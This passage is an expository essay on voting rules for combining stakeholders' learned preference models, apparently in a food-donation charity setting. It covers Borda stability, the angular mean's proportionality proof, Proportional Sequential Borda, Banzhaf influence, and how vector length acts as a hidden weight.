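Kahng and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Their negative result covers every rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent ranking, including the Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze rules. For any φ between 0 and 1, they can construct a large electorate with clear majorities in which prediction errors will almost certainly reverse the order of some pair of options. Their positive result is that if the average Borda scores of two options differ by enough, the chance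 that errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. The required difference depends on the models' accuracy and on a constant that the proof doesn't specify, so a charity with 23 models can't use the result to calculate a safe margin. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, they saw no reversals for φ up to 0.3. At higher values of φ, reversals quickly became rarer as the difference in scores grew.

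This doesn't make Borda the better rule. In the example, it put the shelter first both before and after the errors, against the wishes of 60 of the 100 people. Someone who thinks a 60% majority should win won't find that stability reassuring. Kahng also notes that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because one concerns gaps in Borda scores and the other concerns majorities.

The positive result also depends on the models' errors being independent, which they aren't when the models all lack the same information. If no model has information about which organisations have a working fridge, all of them may overrate the same pantry, and adding more such models won't cancel the mistake.

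Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures more broadly that Borda best preserves an election's result when votes contain random errors. The conjecture compares Borda only with other fair voting methods in which no voter has much influence and an option that loses every head-to-head contest cannot win. So far the proof covers only three candidates, and only errors so heavy that the corrupted votes are almost unrelated to the originals.

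A voting rule's tolerance of errors does not help an outvoted minority. In the 70/30 case, where the two groups rank the options in opposite orders, Borda also reproduces the majority's entire ranking, for any number of options.

### A definition of proportionality

Baharav and colleagues asked whether any fixed vector could treat such a minority better. In their set-up, batches of m options keep arriving and the rule ranks each batch. Voters of the same type have identical vectors, and type i holds a share αᵢ of the weight. A rule satisfies long-run individual proportionality if, averaged over the batches that might arrive, it agrees with each type i on at least a share αᵢ of the pairs of options. For example, it must agree with a type that holds 30% of the weight on at least 30% of pairs, on average.

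The 30% requirement is easy to meet because it counts every pair, including those on which everybody agrees. Two groups whose vectors are at right angles agree on half of all pairs, so a rule that copied the majority's vector would still agree with the minority often enough. Copying the majority fails the requirement only if the two groups' vectors are more than 126° apart.

The floor also protects types rather than roles. In the food-donation study, volunteers held 19% of the vote, split across six models. If the six vectors differ even slightly, each volunteer is a separate type, and the floor guarantees each one agreement on about 3% of pairs. A rule could reverse each volunteer's preferences on 96% of pairs and still meet the floor. To protect volunteers as a group, the charity would first have to give them a single shared vector.

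### The angular mean

The rule that Baharav and colleagues propose is the angular mean. It is the vector θ* that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors:

α₁ · angle(θ*, θ₁)² + α₂ · angle(θ*, θ₂)² + … + αₙ · angle(θ*, θₙ)².

The ordinary average, scaled to length 1, minimises the same sum but with straight-line distances in place of angles. The straight-line distance is like the distance from London to Tokyo through the earth, and the angle is like the distance along the surface.

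Angles are a natural choice because, by the agreement formula, the angle between two vectors is proportional to how often they disagree. The angular mean therefore minimises a sum of squared disagreement rates. If the rates were not squared, the result in the opposed case would match the majority exactly, since each degree towards the minority would add 0.7 to the sum and subtract only 0.3. Squaring makes each further degree away from a group add more to the sum than the last.

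In the opposed 70/30 case, let d be the angle in degrees between the collective vector and the majority's. The minority's vector is 180 − d degrees from the collective vector, so the angular mean minimises 0.7d² + 0.3(180 − d)². The slope of this sum, 1.4d − 0.6(180 − d), is zero at d = 54. The rule then agrees with the majority on (180 − 54)/180 = 70% of pairs and with the minority, 126° away, on (180 − 126)/180 = 30%. Under the arithmetic mean, these figures are 100% and 0%. Whatever the angle between the two groups' vectors, the angular mean with these weights lies 30% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so a 30% minority would win exactly 30% of the disputed pairs in every row of the earlier table.

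Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean satisfies long-run proportionality for any number of types, any number of features and any batch size, under an assumption, discussed below, about the options. The agreement formula holds for each pair in a batch, so it also holds on average across the batch. They therefore only have to show that the angular mean is always within an angle of (1 − αᵢ)π of type i's vector.

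The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the angular mean lies at an angle d from the vector of some type with share α, and d is greater than (1 − α)π. We then move the collective vector by an angle t along the great circle through the two vectors (on a globe, a circle the size of the equator). It moves away from the type's vector, passes the point opposite that vector, and approaches it from the other side.

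Two facts limit the harm to everyone else. When two triangles have two sides and the angle between them in common, the third side is no longer on a sphere than on a flat surface. And since the starting point minimises the sum, the gains and losses from a very small slide must cancel out across all types. Together these facts imply that the other types' part of the sum rises by at most (1 − α)t² − 2αdt. The type's own squared angle changes from d² to (2π − d − t)². With t = 2πα, the whole sum changes by at most

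4πα[(1 − α)π − d],

which is negative because d is greater than (1 − α)π. The new vector would have a smaller sum than the supposed minimum, which is impossible. Mathematicians already knew this bound for vectors on a circle, and Baharav and colleagues believe they are the first to prove it in higher dimensions.

No known formula gives the angular mean directly, so a program has to search for it. The search can in principle get stuck, but the ordinary average is often a good starting point. A small error does little harm because, if the result is 5 degrees off, each type loses agreement on at most 5/180 of its pairs, or about 3 percentage points.

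In the opposed example, the angular mean is either (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81), so the larger weight goes to weeks since the last donation, which neither group cares about. The groups' opinions don't determine whether a long wait should count for or against an organisation. The minority gets its 30% because waiting times vary independently of size, so the second feature works much like a biased coin.

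### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the options' features follow a spherically symmetric distribution, meaning that options at a given distance from the centre are equally likely to lie in any direction. Independent features meet this condition if they follow normal distributions with the same spread, centred on zero. Baharav and colleagues suggest that percentiles of independent features also meet it, but strictly speaking they don't, because two independent percentiles fill a square evenly, which extends further towards its corners.

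Real features are also often correlated, like distance and need in food donation. Suppose size and waiting time in the opposed example are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The vector (0.59, 0.81) then agrees with the minority on only 20% of pairs, while (0.59, −0.81) agrees with it on 42%. The designers could solve this by transforming the features to remove the correlation before measuring angles, provided they know what mix of options to expect.

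A long-run average also allows days when one group disagrees with the entire ranking. If only two organisations are open, the ranking contains a single pair, and one of two opposed groups must disagree with its order. This can happen in larger batches too. If five organisations differ only in size, any fixed vector that distinguishes them ranks them from largest to smallest or from smallest to largest, so one of the groups disagrees with the order of every pair.

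Baharav and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement. In each batch, they take the result of the type that does worst relative to its share, then average these results over many batches. They show that no fixed vector can guarantee proportionality even in this sense by constructing, for every batch size of three or more, a set of voters for whom every vector falls short. The proof uses batches whose options lie almost on a straight line, which are rare but can always occur.

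The practical loss may be small. The upper limit on a rule's loss by this stricter measure shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, so having four times as many organisations about halves it. With hundreds of organisations to rank, a rule that is proportional in the long run should be nearly proportional on most days. The limit is much looser when some type has a very small share.

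### Proportional Sequential Borda

A rule that guarantees proportionality within every batch cannot use a fixed vector. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) describes one such rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, which builds the ranking from the top. The Borda winner takes first place, and each voter then loses weight in proportion to how much they contributed to the winner's score. The Borda winner among the remaining options, under the new weights, takes second place, and so on. On any batch, whatever the distribution of options, each type agrees with the final ranking on at least its share of the pairs, rounded down.

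In an example with five organisations, A to E, a 70% majority ranks them alphabetically and the 30% minority ranks them in reverse. A comes first and gets all its points from the majority, so only the majority loses weight, and the minority counts for more in the later rounds. The guarantee is that, of the ten pairs of organisations, the final ranking agrees with the majority on at least seven and with the minority on at least three. Since the groups disagree on every pair, the ranking must agree with the majority on exactly seven and with the minority on exactly three, as A, B, E, D, C does. If the organisations differ only in size, no scoring vector can produce that ranking.

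In exchange, the charity loses a fixed rule that people can inspect. As under ordinary Borda, other organisations can affect whether the shelter ranks above the pantry, but here earlier picks have also reduced some voters' weight. If the pantry asked why it came fourth, the charity would have to explain how the weights changed over the first three picks, whereas with a fixed vector it could show a short list of points. The procedure is public and anyone with the models could rerun it, so the decision wouldn't be arbitrary, but the pantry would find it much harder to predict or contest. The charity would also have to keep every individual model in use, while a fixed vector would let it delete them.

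This exchange may gain nothing for a charity like 412 Food Rescue, because each carload goes to a single organisation. The rule's first pick is the ordinary Borda winner, so both rules would choose the same organisation. The choice of rule would matter more for a list of twelve like the one in the field study, where smaller groups would have more say over the later places.

The angular mean has a similar weakness. If 100 organisations with independent, normally distributed features are available in the opposed example, the minority rates the angular mean's top choice above average in only about 4% of batches. Following one randomly chosen person would send the food to the minority's favourite 30% of the time. The proportionality guarantees are based on counting pairs in a complete ranking, and most of those pairs are between organisations that won't get the food. Baharav and colleagues leave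 decisions other than ranking to future work.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Long before anyone trained preference models, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's preferences with weights. His theorem, published in 1955, has three conditions. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function uᵢ represents them. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms. And whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. The group's utility must then have the form

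U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant.

If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever some members do and no member prefers the other, it is always possible to choose positive weights.

The theorem gives only limited support for taking the arithmetic mean of scoring vectors, even though adding utilities of the form θᵢ · x amounts to adding the vectors. It doesn't determine the weights, because a person's utility has no natural scale, and doubling uᵢ while halving wᵢ leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The learned vectors also may not be the utilities that the theorem requires, because choices between pairs of organisations don't show how people feel about gambles.

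The angular mean usually has the same form, a weighted sum of the vectors, with each type's share multiplied by d / sin d, where d is the angle between that type's vector and the result. This factor is close to 1 when the angle is small and grows as the angle increases. When the groups are 150° apart, it raises a 30% minority's weight in the sum to 42%.

Exactly opposed groups are an exception. If two organisations differ only in waiting time, both groups are indifferent between them, yet the angular mean ranks one above the other, which violates Harsanyi's third condition. Anyone who insists on that condition can only follow the majority on every pair, follow the minority on every pair, or treat all the organisations as equal. Someone who finds all three options unacceptable has a reason to reject the condition in this case.

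Even where the condition holds, it does not determine how power is divided between roles. Two charities that average their models, one giving staff 46% of the weight and the other 13%, both satisfy the theorem.

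## How a role weight becomes influence

A group's influence is how often or how far it changes the collective result, and it can be much larger or smaller than the group's weight. If a charity gives staff 46% of the votes, that weight determines how many points the staff's models can assign. How often those points change who gets the food also depends on the voting rule, how the other groups vote, and how the program builds each model.

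### The weighted Borda rule

Under the weighted Borda rule, the points from each model's ranking count as many times as the model has votes. If group g has W_g votes and n_g models, and there are m options, then option x scores

B(x) = Σ_g (W_g / n_g) · Σ_(i in g) (m − rank_i(x)),

where rank_i(x) is the option's place in model i's ranking.

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) uses a version of this formula to choose between strategies written by a language model, and calls the multiplier a stakeholder's "influence weight". Replacing the weighted vote with simple averaging lowered the system's score by 2.4 points out of 50 on 30 invented scenarios. But a language model assigned the score by judging the quality of the strategies, so the score doesn't show how much influence the weights gave anyone.

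An invented example with the food-donation study's group sizes shows the effect weights can have. The three staff models and six volunteer models all rank three organisations in the order a, b, c. The eight recipient models rank them c, b, a, and the six donor models rank them b, c, a.

| Weighting | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per model (23 votes) | 18 | 29 | 22 | b |
| Equal group weights (25 votes each) | 100 | 125 | 75 | b |
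| The study's role weights (46/24/19/11) | 130 | 111 | 59 | a |

In the last row, staff and volunteers have 65 votes between them, and each vote gives two points to a and one to b. The recipients' 24 votes add 24 points to b and 48 to c, and the donors' 11 votes add 22 to b and 11 to c.

With one vote per model, *b* wins because every group ranks it first or second. With equal group weights, *b* still wins, but *a* moves from last place to second. With the study's weights, which are the averages of the participants' proposals, *a* wins even though 14 of the 23 models rank it last. If the other three groups kept their relative shares, *a* would win whenever staff held more than a third of the votes.

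The volunteers' share of the votes falls from 26% in the first row to 19% in the last, yet only the last row gives them their favourite. This is because they happened to agree with the group that gained the most weight. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, distinguish success, which is getting an outcome that matches one's preferences, from voting power, which is the ability to change the outcome. The volunteers' success here had little to do with their voting power.

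Voting power is easy to work out here because a leads b by 19 points. If one staff model swapped a and b, b would win by 126 to 115. Three volunteer models would have to move b to the top and a to the bottom for b to win, since two would only produce a tie. Seven of the eight recipient models would have to move b above c. The donors' models couldn't change the winner, because they already rank b first and a last, and their 11 votes can't bring c close to the lead.

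The recipients also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Seven of them could change the winner from their last choice to their second by pretending to prefer b to c. This example contradicts Tanugula and colleagues' description of the weighted Borda rule as robust to strategic manipulation.

### If each group voted as a bloc

One worked case can't measure a group's influence in general, because different rankings would give different answers. The usual approach is to count how often the group's vote would decide the result across all the ways the others could vote. For votes between two options, the best-known such measure is the Banzhaf index, also called the Penrose-Banzhaf index, after Lionel Penrose's work in 1946 and John Banzhaf's in 1965.

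Suppose each of the charity's groups casts all its votes for the same option, and an option needs more than 50 of the 100 votes. A group has a swing whenever some combination of other groups lacks a majority without it and has one with it. In its normalised form, the index is

Banzhaf index of a group = the group's swings / all groups' swings.

With four groups, each has eight combinations of the others to check, including the empty one.

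| Group | Votes | Combinations to which it gives a majority | Swings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Recipients; volunteers; donors; any two of these | 6 | 1/2 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Staff; volunteers and donors | 2 | 1/6 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Staff; recipients and donors | 2 | 1/6 |
| Donors | 11 | Staff; recipients and volunteers | 2 | 1/6 |

Staff can win with the support of any one other group, and they lose only if the other three unite against them. A partner with 11 votes helps staff as much as one with 24, so donors and recipients have the same influence, although the participants gave recipients more than twice the weight.

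A charity could therefore make a concession that has no effect. If it moved six votes from staff to recipients, the weights would be 40, 30, 19 and 11. Staff could still win with any single partner, and the other groups would still all have to unite to beat them, so no bloc vote between two options would come out differently. Moving five votes to staff instead would give them 51 and reduce every other group's influence to zero.

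Each of the study's models ranked the organisations separately, so a group's votes could split and partly cancel out. If all 23 models chose independently between two options with equal probability, an approximate calculation with the study's weights gives staff 52% of the swings, recipients 21%, volunteers 17% and donors 10%. These shares are much closer to the role weights of 46, 24, 19 and 11 than the shares under bloc voting. A role weight is a better guide to influence when the people in each role disagree among themselves.

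A group can therefore also gain influence by voting together, even if the weights stay the same. If every group voted as a bloc, donors' share of the swings would rise from about 10% to one sixth.

### More than two options

The Banzhaf index covers only two options, but the charity's program ranks hundreds of organisations. Kurz and colleagues extend the index to any number of options. They treat every possible set of rankings as equally likely, change one voter's ranking at random and record how often the winner changes. They divide that frequency by the frequency for a dictator, so the result runs from 0 for a voter who never affects the winner to 1 for a dictator.

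They apply it to a committee in which three groups cast 6, 5 and 3 votes as blocs. With two candidates, any two groups can outvote the third, so all three have the same influence. The table gives the index for three candidates.

| Voting rule | 6 votes | 5 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

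Under Copeland, the weights make no difference, because any two groups still form a majority and no single group does. Under plurality, the group with 5 votes has no more influence than the group with 3. Only Borda gives all three groups different amounts of influence. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2017) also found in *Weighted Committee Games*, an earlier study of the same kind of committee, that decisions can be much more sensitive to weights under Borda than under the other rules they compared. The equality between donors and recipients in the Banzhaf table would therefore probably disappear if the charity's groups used Borda to rank three or more organisations.

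Borda also makes it hard for a large group to guarantee its first choice. In the worst case, everyone else ranks the group's favourite last and its second choice first. To be certain of winning with three options, the group therefore needs more than two thirds of the votes, while under plurality it needs only a majority. With m options, it needs a share greater than (m − 1)/m, which is 99% for 100 organisations. Staff with 46% of the votes can influence many decisions but can't guarantee the outcome of any particular one.

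Kurz and colleagues also apply the index to the executive board of the International Monetary Fund, where 24 directors elect the managing director. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, and Japan, in second place, has 6.1%. If the board chose between three candidates by plurality, the index would be 0.70 for the United States and 0.20 for Japan. The United States would then have 3.5 times as much influence as Japan, with 2.7 times as many votes.

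All these figures depend on the assumption that voters rank the options independently and that every ranking is equally likely. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has little empirical support. It clearly fails for the food charity, whose groups mostly agreed that food should travel short distances and reach organisations in need. When all the groups want the same outcome by a wide margin, none of them can change it alone. The index is useful for comparing rules before anyone knows how people will vote, but it doesn't predict who will decide a particular donation.

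### A united opposition

The Banzhaf index averages over all possible votes, so it also doesn't show how a group fares in the cases it fears most. Suppose staff have 46% of the weight and everyone else opposes them on everything. As in the earlier 70/30 case, averaging and Borda would both produce the majority's ranking, so staff would lose on every pair, even though they had half of all influence by the Banzhaf index. With the angular mean, the ranking would match theirs on 46% of pairs in the long run, given the method's assumptions about the options.

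If staff had 51% instead, averaging and Borda would agree with them on every pair, and the angular mean would agree with them on 51% of pairs. Five points of weight can therefore give a group full control or very little extra influence, depending on a choice of formula that many stakeholders would take for a technical detail.

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes letting groups such as developers and users decide how much each performance measure counts in AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. The framework estimates how much each group values each measure and converts this into a number w_hk for group h and measure k. A measure's combined weight is the sum over all groups of a_h · w_hk, where a_h is the group's own importance weight. Waggoner argues that this is fair to groups in the sense that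 none can dominate unless its a_h gives it higher authority.

The formula doesn't guarantee that. Suppose developers and nurses have equal importance weights. Developers value accuracy at 6 and interpretability (how easily people can understand the system's reasons) at 2, while nurses value them at 1 and 3. Each group values its favourite measure three times as much as the other measure, but the totals are 7 for accuracy and 5 for interpretability. The developers prevail only because their numbers are larger. If each group's numbers added up to 1, the two measures would tie. Waggoner also suggests an exponential conversion, which would make the totals about 406 and 27 and leave the nurses with hardly any influence.

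This is hard to avoid because, under one of the framework's axioms, multiplying all of a group's values by a constant must also multiply its w_hk by some power of that constant. Unless the power is zero, a group with larger values gets more weight. Waggoner's alternative formula, which divides by the sum of the a_h, doesn't help because it shrinks every measure by the same factor.

Scaling each group's numbers to the same total would fix this, but a small difference in a_h could still let one group dominate. If the developers get 54% and the nurses 46%, accuracy has a combined weight of 0.52 after scaling and interpretability has 0.48. If each extra point of accuracy in the systems on the market comes with one less point of interpretability, the benchmark will rank them all by accuracy, and the nurses will lose every comparison. Waggoner could fairly reply that 54% does represent higher authority,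 but someone who sets weights of 54 and 46 probably doesn't expect one group to win every time. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show how often real groups would be this divided.

### Vector length as a hidden weight

Individual preference models can have the same problem with large numbers, even if everyone answers the same questions. In the first example, the driver's long vector pulled the unscaled average towards the driver's opinion, and answering more consistently can be enough to lengthen a person's vector. Suppose a person's true priorities are β, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise when they compare two options. Only the ratio β/σ affects their choices, so β and σ can't be estimated separately from those choices. The usual solution is to fit everyone's model as if σ were 1, which makes the learned vector θ equal to β/σ. Halving the noise therefore doubles the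 vector's length.

This is a general feature of such models. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that, in another common choice model, multiplying someone's utilities changes their choices in the same way as multiplying their consistency. *Nested logit* (2026) makes the same point about models for choices among grouped options, where the estimated coefficients adjust to whatever scale the researcher fixes. Fixing the scale is harmless when predicting one person's choices, but it affects the result when someone adds several people's vectors together.

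The table shows how much, for a test pair whose features differ by one unit in the direction the person cares about. The score gap for such a pair equals the length of the vector.

| How often the person picks the option they favour | Length of learned vector | Weight in an unscaled average, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 69% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 4 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 8 |

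One very consistent person therefore counts as much as eight hesitant ones. If a scoring vector fits someone's answers perfectly, lengthening it always improves the fit slightly, so the most likely vector has no finite length. The length the program returns then depends on when it stops searching or on any penalty it applies to large numbers.

Role weights multiply these lengths, so a group's actual influence may differ from its published weight. In the united opposition example, where staff have 46% of the weight, staff lose every disputed pair if everyone picks their favoured option in the test pair 84% of the time. If staff do so 89% of the time and the others stay at 84%, staff vectors have a length of 1.23 and the others' 0.99. Multiplying by the weights of 0.46 and 0.54 gives about 0.56 for staff and 0.54 for the others, so staff win every disputed pair. A person's consistency over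 50 questions could easily vary by five percentage points by chance.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the models vote. They also scaled the vectors before averaging them for the graphs of each group's priorities. An unscaled average might well have favoured staff beyond their 46% weight. In the 50-question test, the staff's learned models were 92% accurate, against an average of 77% for the volunteers'. People with predictable answers tend to have longer vectors, although accuracy doesn't measure vector length directly.

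The hand-written rules would have caused a bigger problem, because participants could use any range of points, and the researchers' examples went up to 30. Scores that large would have far outweighed a learned vector with a length of 1 or 2, so anyone who chose the hand-written rule would have accidentally gained much more influence.

Scaling all the vectors to length 1 removes the effect of consistency, but the result still depends on the units of the features. In the first example, the dispatcher and driver have vectors of (1, −2) and (5, −1) for poverty and travel time. In the average of their scaled vectors, an hour of driving counts 76% as much as a 60-point difference in poverty. If the designer measures travel in half-hours, the vectors become (1, −1) and (5, −0.5), and each still ranks every organisation as before. But after scaling and averaging, an hour of driving counts 95% as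 much as the same difference in poverty.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* uses another convention, which sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. A charity could rescale each person's scores for a fixed list of organisations in the same way. The units of the features would then no longer matter, but the choice of organisations on the list would. Each convention assumes a way to compare one person's preferences with another's, and we can't tell from people's choices alone which is right.

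### Inferring weights from past decisions

So far someone has chosen the weights in advance. An organisation that has never written any down may still have favoured some groups over others for years, and its records might reveal by how much. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to recover such weights. They assume that the decision-maker judges each option by a weighted power mean of the utilities u₁, …, u_d that it gives d people:

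M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p).

The weights add up to 1, and p sets how M treats inequality. When p is 1, M is a weighted sum. As p approaches 0, M becomes a weighted product, which penalises options that leave someone with very little. As p falls towards minus infinity, M comes to depend only on the worst-off person, and the weights no longer affect the result.

Two invented decisions show how this works. A dispatcher has to weigh the utilities of staff and recipients, and w is the weight on staff. The dispatcher first chooses an option worth 6 to staff and 2 to recipients over one worth 4 and 5. If p is 1, this means

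6w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 5(1 − w),

so w must be greater than 0.6. Later the dispatcher chooses an option worth 3 to staff and 7 to recipients over one worth 5 and 1, which implies that w is less than 0.75. Two decisions have already narrowed the staff's weight to between 60% and 75%. The first also rules out a dispatcher who cares only about the worse-off group, since that dispatcher would have taken the 4 and 5.

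But the answer depends on p. If the dispatcher uses the weighted product, the same two decisions put w between 0.69 and 0.79. A weight of 0.65 fits the first assumption but falls outside this range. The method therefore has to estimate p and the weights together. It tries many values of p and searches for the best weights for each.

Pardeshi and colleagues consider two kinds of data. In one, the decision-maker gives every option a number for its overall value, which few organisations would have on file. In the other, the data show only which of two options the decision-maker preferred. Both kinds also require every person's utility for every option. The researchers prove that, for d people, the number of comparisons needed grows no faster than d log d when the weights are unknown, and log d when they are known. Under the d log d bound, 23 people need about 13 times as many comparisons as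 four groups. But treating each group as one person requires a single utility for the whole group, so its members' utilities must still be combined.

They tested the method on utilities from 18 of the stakeholder models in the food-donation study. For the comparisons, they set p to −1.62, drew a random set of weights, generated noisy choices from them and tried to recover the weights. The estimates came closer to the true weights with less noise and as the number of samples rose from 500 to 8,000. This is good evidence that the search works when the assumptions hold, though they can't prove that it always finds the best answer. It isn't evidence of how the charity weighted its stakeholders, because the researchers made up both the weights and the choices.

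Applying the method to the charity's actual records would be harder. The utilities would have to be on a common scale, and the hidden weights described above would return. If the recipients' utilities in the example were twice as large, the first decision would imply a staff weight above 75% instead of above 60%, even though nobody's preferences or choices had changed. Pardeshi and colleagues take the utilities as given and leave errors in them to future work.

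The records would also have to show which options the dispatcher turned down. Dispatchers often chose from memory, so they never rejected the pantries they had forgotten. A program could generate many comparisons by pairing each chosen organisation with the hundreds of others that were eligible, but it would count the forgotten pantries as rejected. If those pantries were mostly in poor neighbourhoods, the method would infer a low weight on the people who wanted the food to go there, when the dispatchers had only forgotten the pantries.

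## Computer experiments on recorded preferences

Researchers have also built models from real people's answers and compared the results of applying different rules to those models. Baharav and colleagues did this with five rules and three main datasets.

### The original data

The first dataset contains 19 voters from the food-donation study. The second comes from 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They based their choices on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past alcoholism and criminal record. The third is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Its 137 "voters" are countries, because the researchers fitted one model to all the answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses.

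Baharav and colleagues gave all voters equal weight and had each rule rank 2,000 random batches of ten invented options. The five rules were the arithmetic mean, the angular mean, Borda, Proportional Sequential Borda and the geometric median. The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to everyone's vectors, rather than the sum of squared distances, so outliers affect it less.

The results were measured by proportionality level. Each voter's ratio is the share of pairs on which the voter agrees with the collective ranking, divided by the voter's share of the weight. The rule's level is the lowest of these ratios. With 19 equally weighted voters, each has a claim to agreement on 1/19 of the pairs, or about 5%, and a level of 1 means that the worst-off voter gets exactly that share. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published levels.

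| Dataset | Voters | Level under the five rules | Agreement needed for a level of 1 | Worst-off voter's actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | 19 | 11 | 5.3% | 58% |
| Kidney | 404 | 132 to 135 | 0.2% | 33% |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 111 | 0.7% | 81% |

Every rule easily exceeds the required level, but that level is very low. A ranking unrelated to a voter's own would agree with it on about half the pairs. The worst-off kidney voter therefore did worse than they would have with a random ranking, even though the rules scored more than 130 times the required level. That voter may have had unusual opinions that no rule should put ahead of the other 403 people's, or may have answered carelessly, in which case their vector is mostly noise.

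The food-rescue result also shows that a rule can meet this requirement without applying role weights. With everyone counting equally, even the worst-off voter agreed with 58% of pairs, more than the 46% that staff could claim under the field study's weights. On options like these, the charity could promise staff 46% of the vote, count everyone equally, and still meet the requirement.

The Moral Machine's 81% is the least informative of the three figures, because each country's model pools the answers of people who disagree with one another. Some of these people may agree with the collective ranking much less than their country's model matches it.

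The rules gave almost the same results because the voters' vectors pointed in similar directions. The average angle between two voters was 21 degrees for the Moral Machine, 57 for the kidney data and 62 for food rescue. At such angles, the angular mean gives distant voters little extra weight. A voter 45 degrees from the result gets only 11% more, and most voters get a similar increase, so their relative weights hardly change. In the food-rescue data, the two means were 1.1 degrees apart. By the earlier agreement formula, about one pair in 160 would change order if the charity switched from one mean to the other.

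### The two most divisive features

To see what happens when people disagree more, Baharav and colleagues reduced each dataset to the two features that made the angles between voters vary most. For food rescue, these were the time since the last donation and the total number of donations received. For the kidney data, they were past alcoholism and criminal record. For the Moral Machine, they were whether the group included a large woman and whether it included a male executive. The average angle between voters rose to 78–86 degrees, and in each dataset some voters were almost exactly opposed.

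The table gives the levels, with the worst-off voter's agreement in brackets (arithmetic).

| Rule | Food rescue | Kidney | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 (10%) | 0.3 (0.1%) | 0.4 (0.3%) |
| Geometric median | 0.7 (4%) | 4.5 (1.1%) | 0.9 (0.7%) |
| Angular mean | 2.8 (15%) | 3.3 (0.8%) | 1.9 (1.4%) |
| Borda | 1.7 (9%) | 11 (2.7%) | 4.5 (3.3%) |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 (30%) | 76 (19%) | 30 (22%) |

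The angular mean stays above 1 throughout, as the theorem guarantees, while the arithmetic mean falls below 1 twice. In the kidney data, the angular mean's level is 11 times the arithmetic mean's. But the bracketed figures show that the worst-off voter still loses more than 99% of pairs under either rule. When hundreds of voters' vectors point in widely scattered directions, at least one is usually close to the opposite of any fixed vector. Proportional Sequential Borda, which isn't limited to one vector, does far better.

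Borda did better than the angular mean for the worst-off voter on two of the three datasets, so the proportional rule isn't always best for that voter. The order changed when Baharav and colleagues picked small sets of voters who formed widely separated clusters. In these sets, the levels of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in step with the number of voters, which means the worst-off voter's agreement stayed about the same as voters were added. The other rules stayed near 1 and often fell below it, and at a level near 1 that agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The researchers couldn't run this test on the original features because no sample of voters was divided enough to qualify.

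Cutting the data down to two features also exaggerates weak opinions. Suppose a volunteer's full vector puts almost all its weight on poverty and distance, with only 0.02 on the time since the last donation and −0.01 on total donations. Scaling the two remaining weights to length 1 turns them into 0.89 and −0.45, so the volunteer now counts as much as someone who cares deeply about both features. The direction of such a vector may mostly reflect error in the original estimate.

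These tests can therefore show which rules fail when people are divided, but not how divided real stakeholders are. They also resemble one real situation. If two patients have waited equally long and have the same prospects but only one has a criminal record, agreeing about waiting times doesn't help anyone choose between them. Even then, the division may be modest. Baharav and colleagues made the same cut in two smaller kidney studies, of 17 and 43 people, and every rule scored between 2.8 and 4.3.

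They also repeated the tests with options bunched along one direction, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the mix of options. They report that the angular mean was still proportional.

### Random weights are not role weights

All these results come from weighting voters equally. In an appendix, Baharav and colleagues drew one set of random weights for each dataset. On the original features, the rules still came out nearly alike, but the levels fell to about 3 for food rescue, 40 for kidneys and 22 for the Moral Machine. Much of the fall comes from the way the measure works, because a voter who draws a quarter of the weight can't have a level above 4, even if the rule agrees with them on every pair.

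According to the appendix, the rules kept the same order within each dataset, but its figures include an exception. On the two-feature Moral Machine data, the arithmetic mean scored 2.4 and the angular mean 1.5, whereas with equal weights they had scored 0.4 and 1.9. A single random draw can't show whether this reversal was due to chance, but it does show that a method that looks unfair under one set of weights can look better than its rival under another.

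Random weights are a poor substitute for role weights because they are assigned regardless of people's opinions, while role weights go to people with the same job, who may want the same things. In the food-rescue data, raising the staff's share would push the collective rule towards the staff's priorities. The paper doesn't include a run with the field study's own role weights, which would show how far. If the records still show who belonged to which group, that run should be quick, since all the experiments in the paper together take about an hour on a 12-core machine.

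### One winner at a time

The proportionality level counts pairs in a full ranking, but a carload of food goes to one organisation. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies repeated decisions with a single winner in each round. Voters approve one or more options per round. If the same 30% of voters all approve a common option in every round, roughly 30% of the decisions should go their way.

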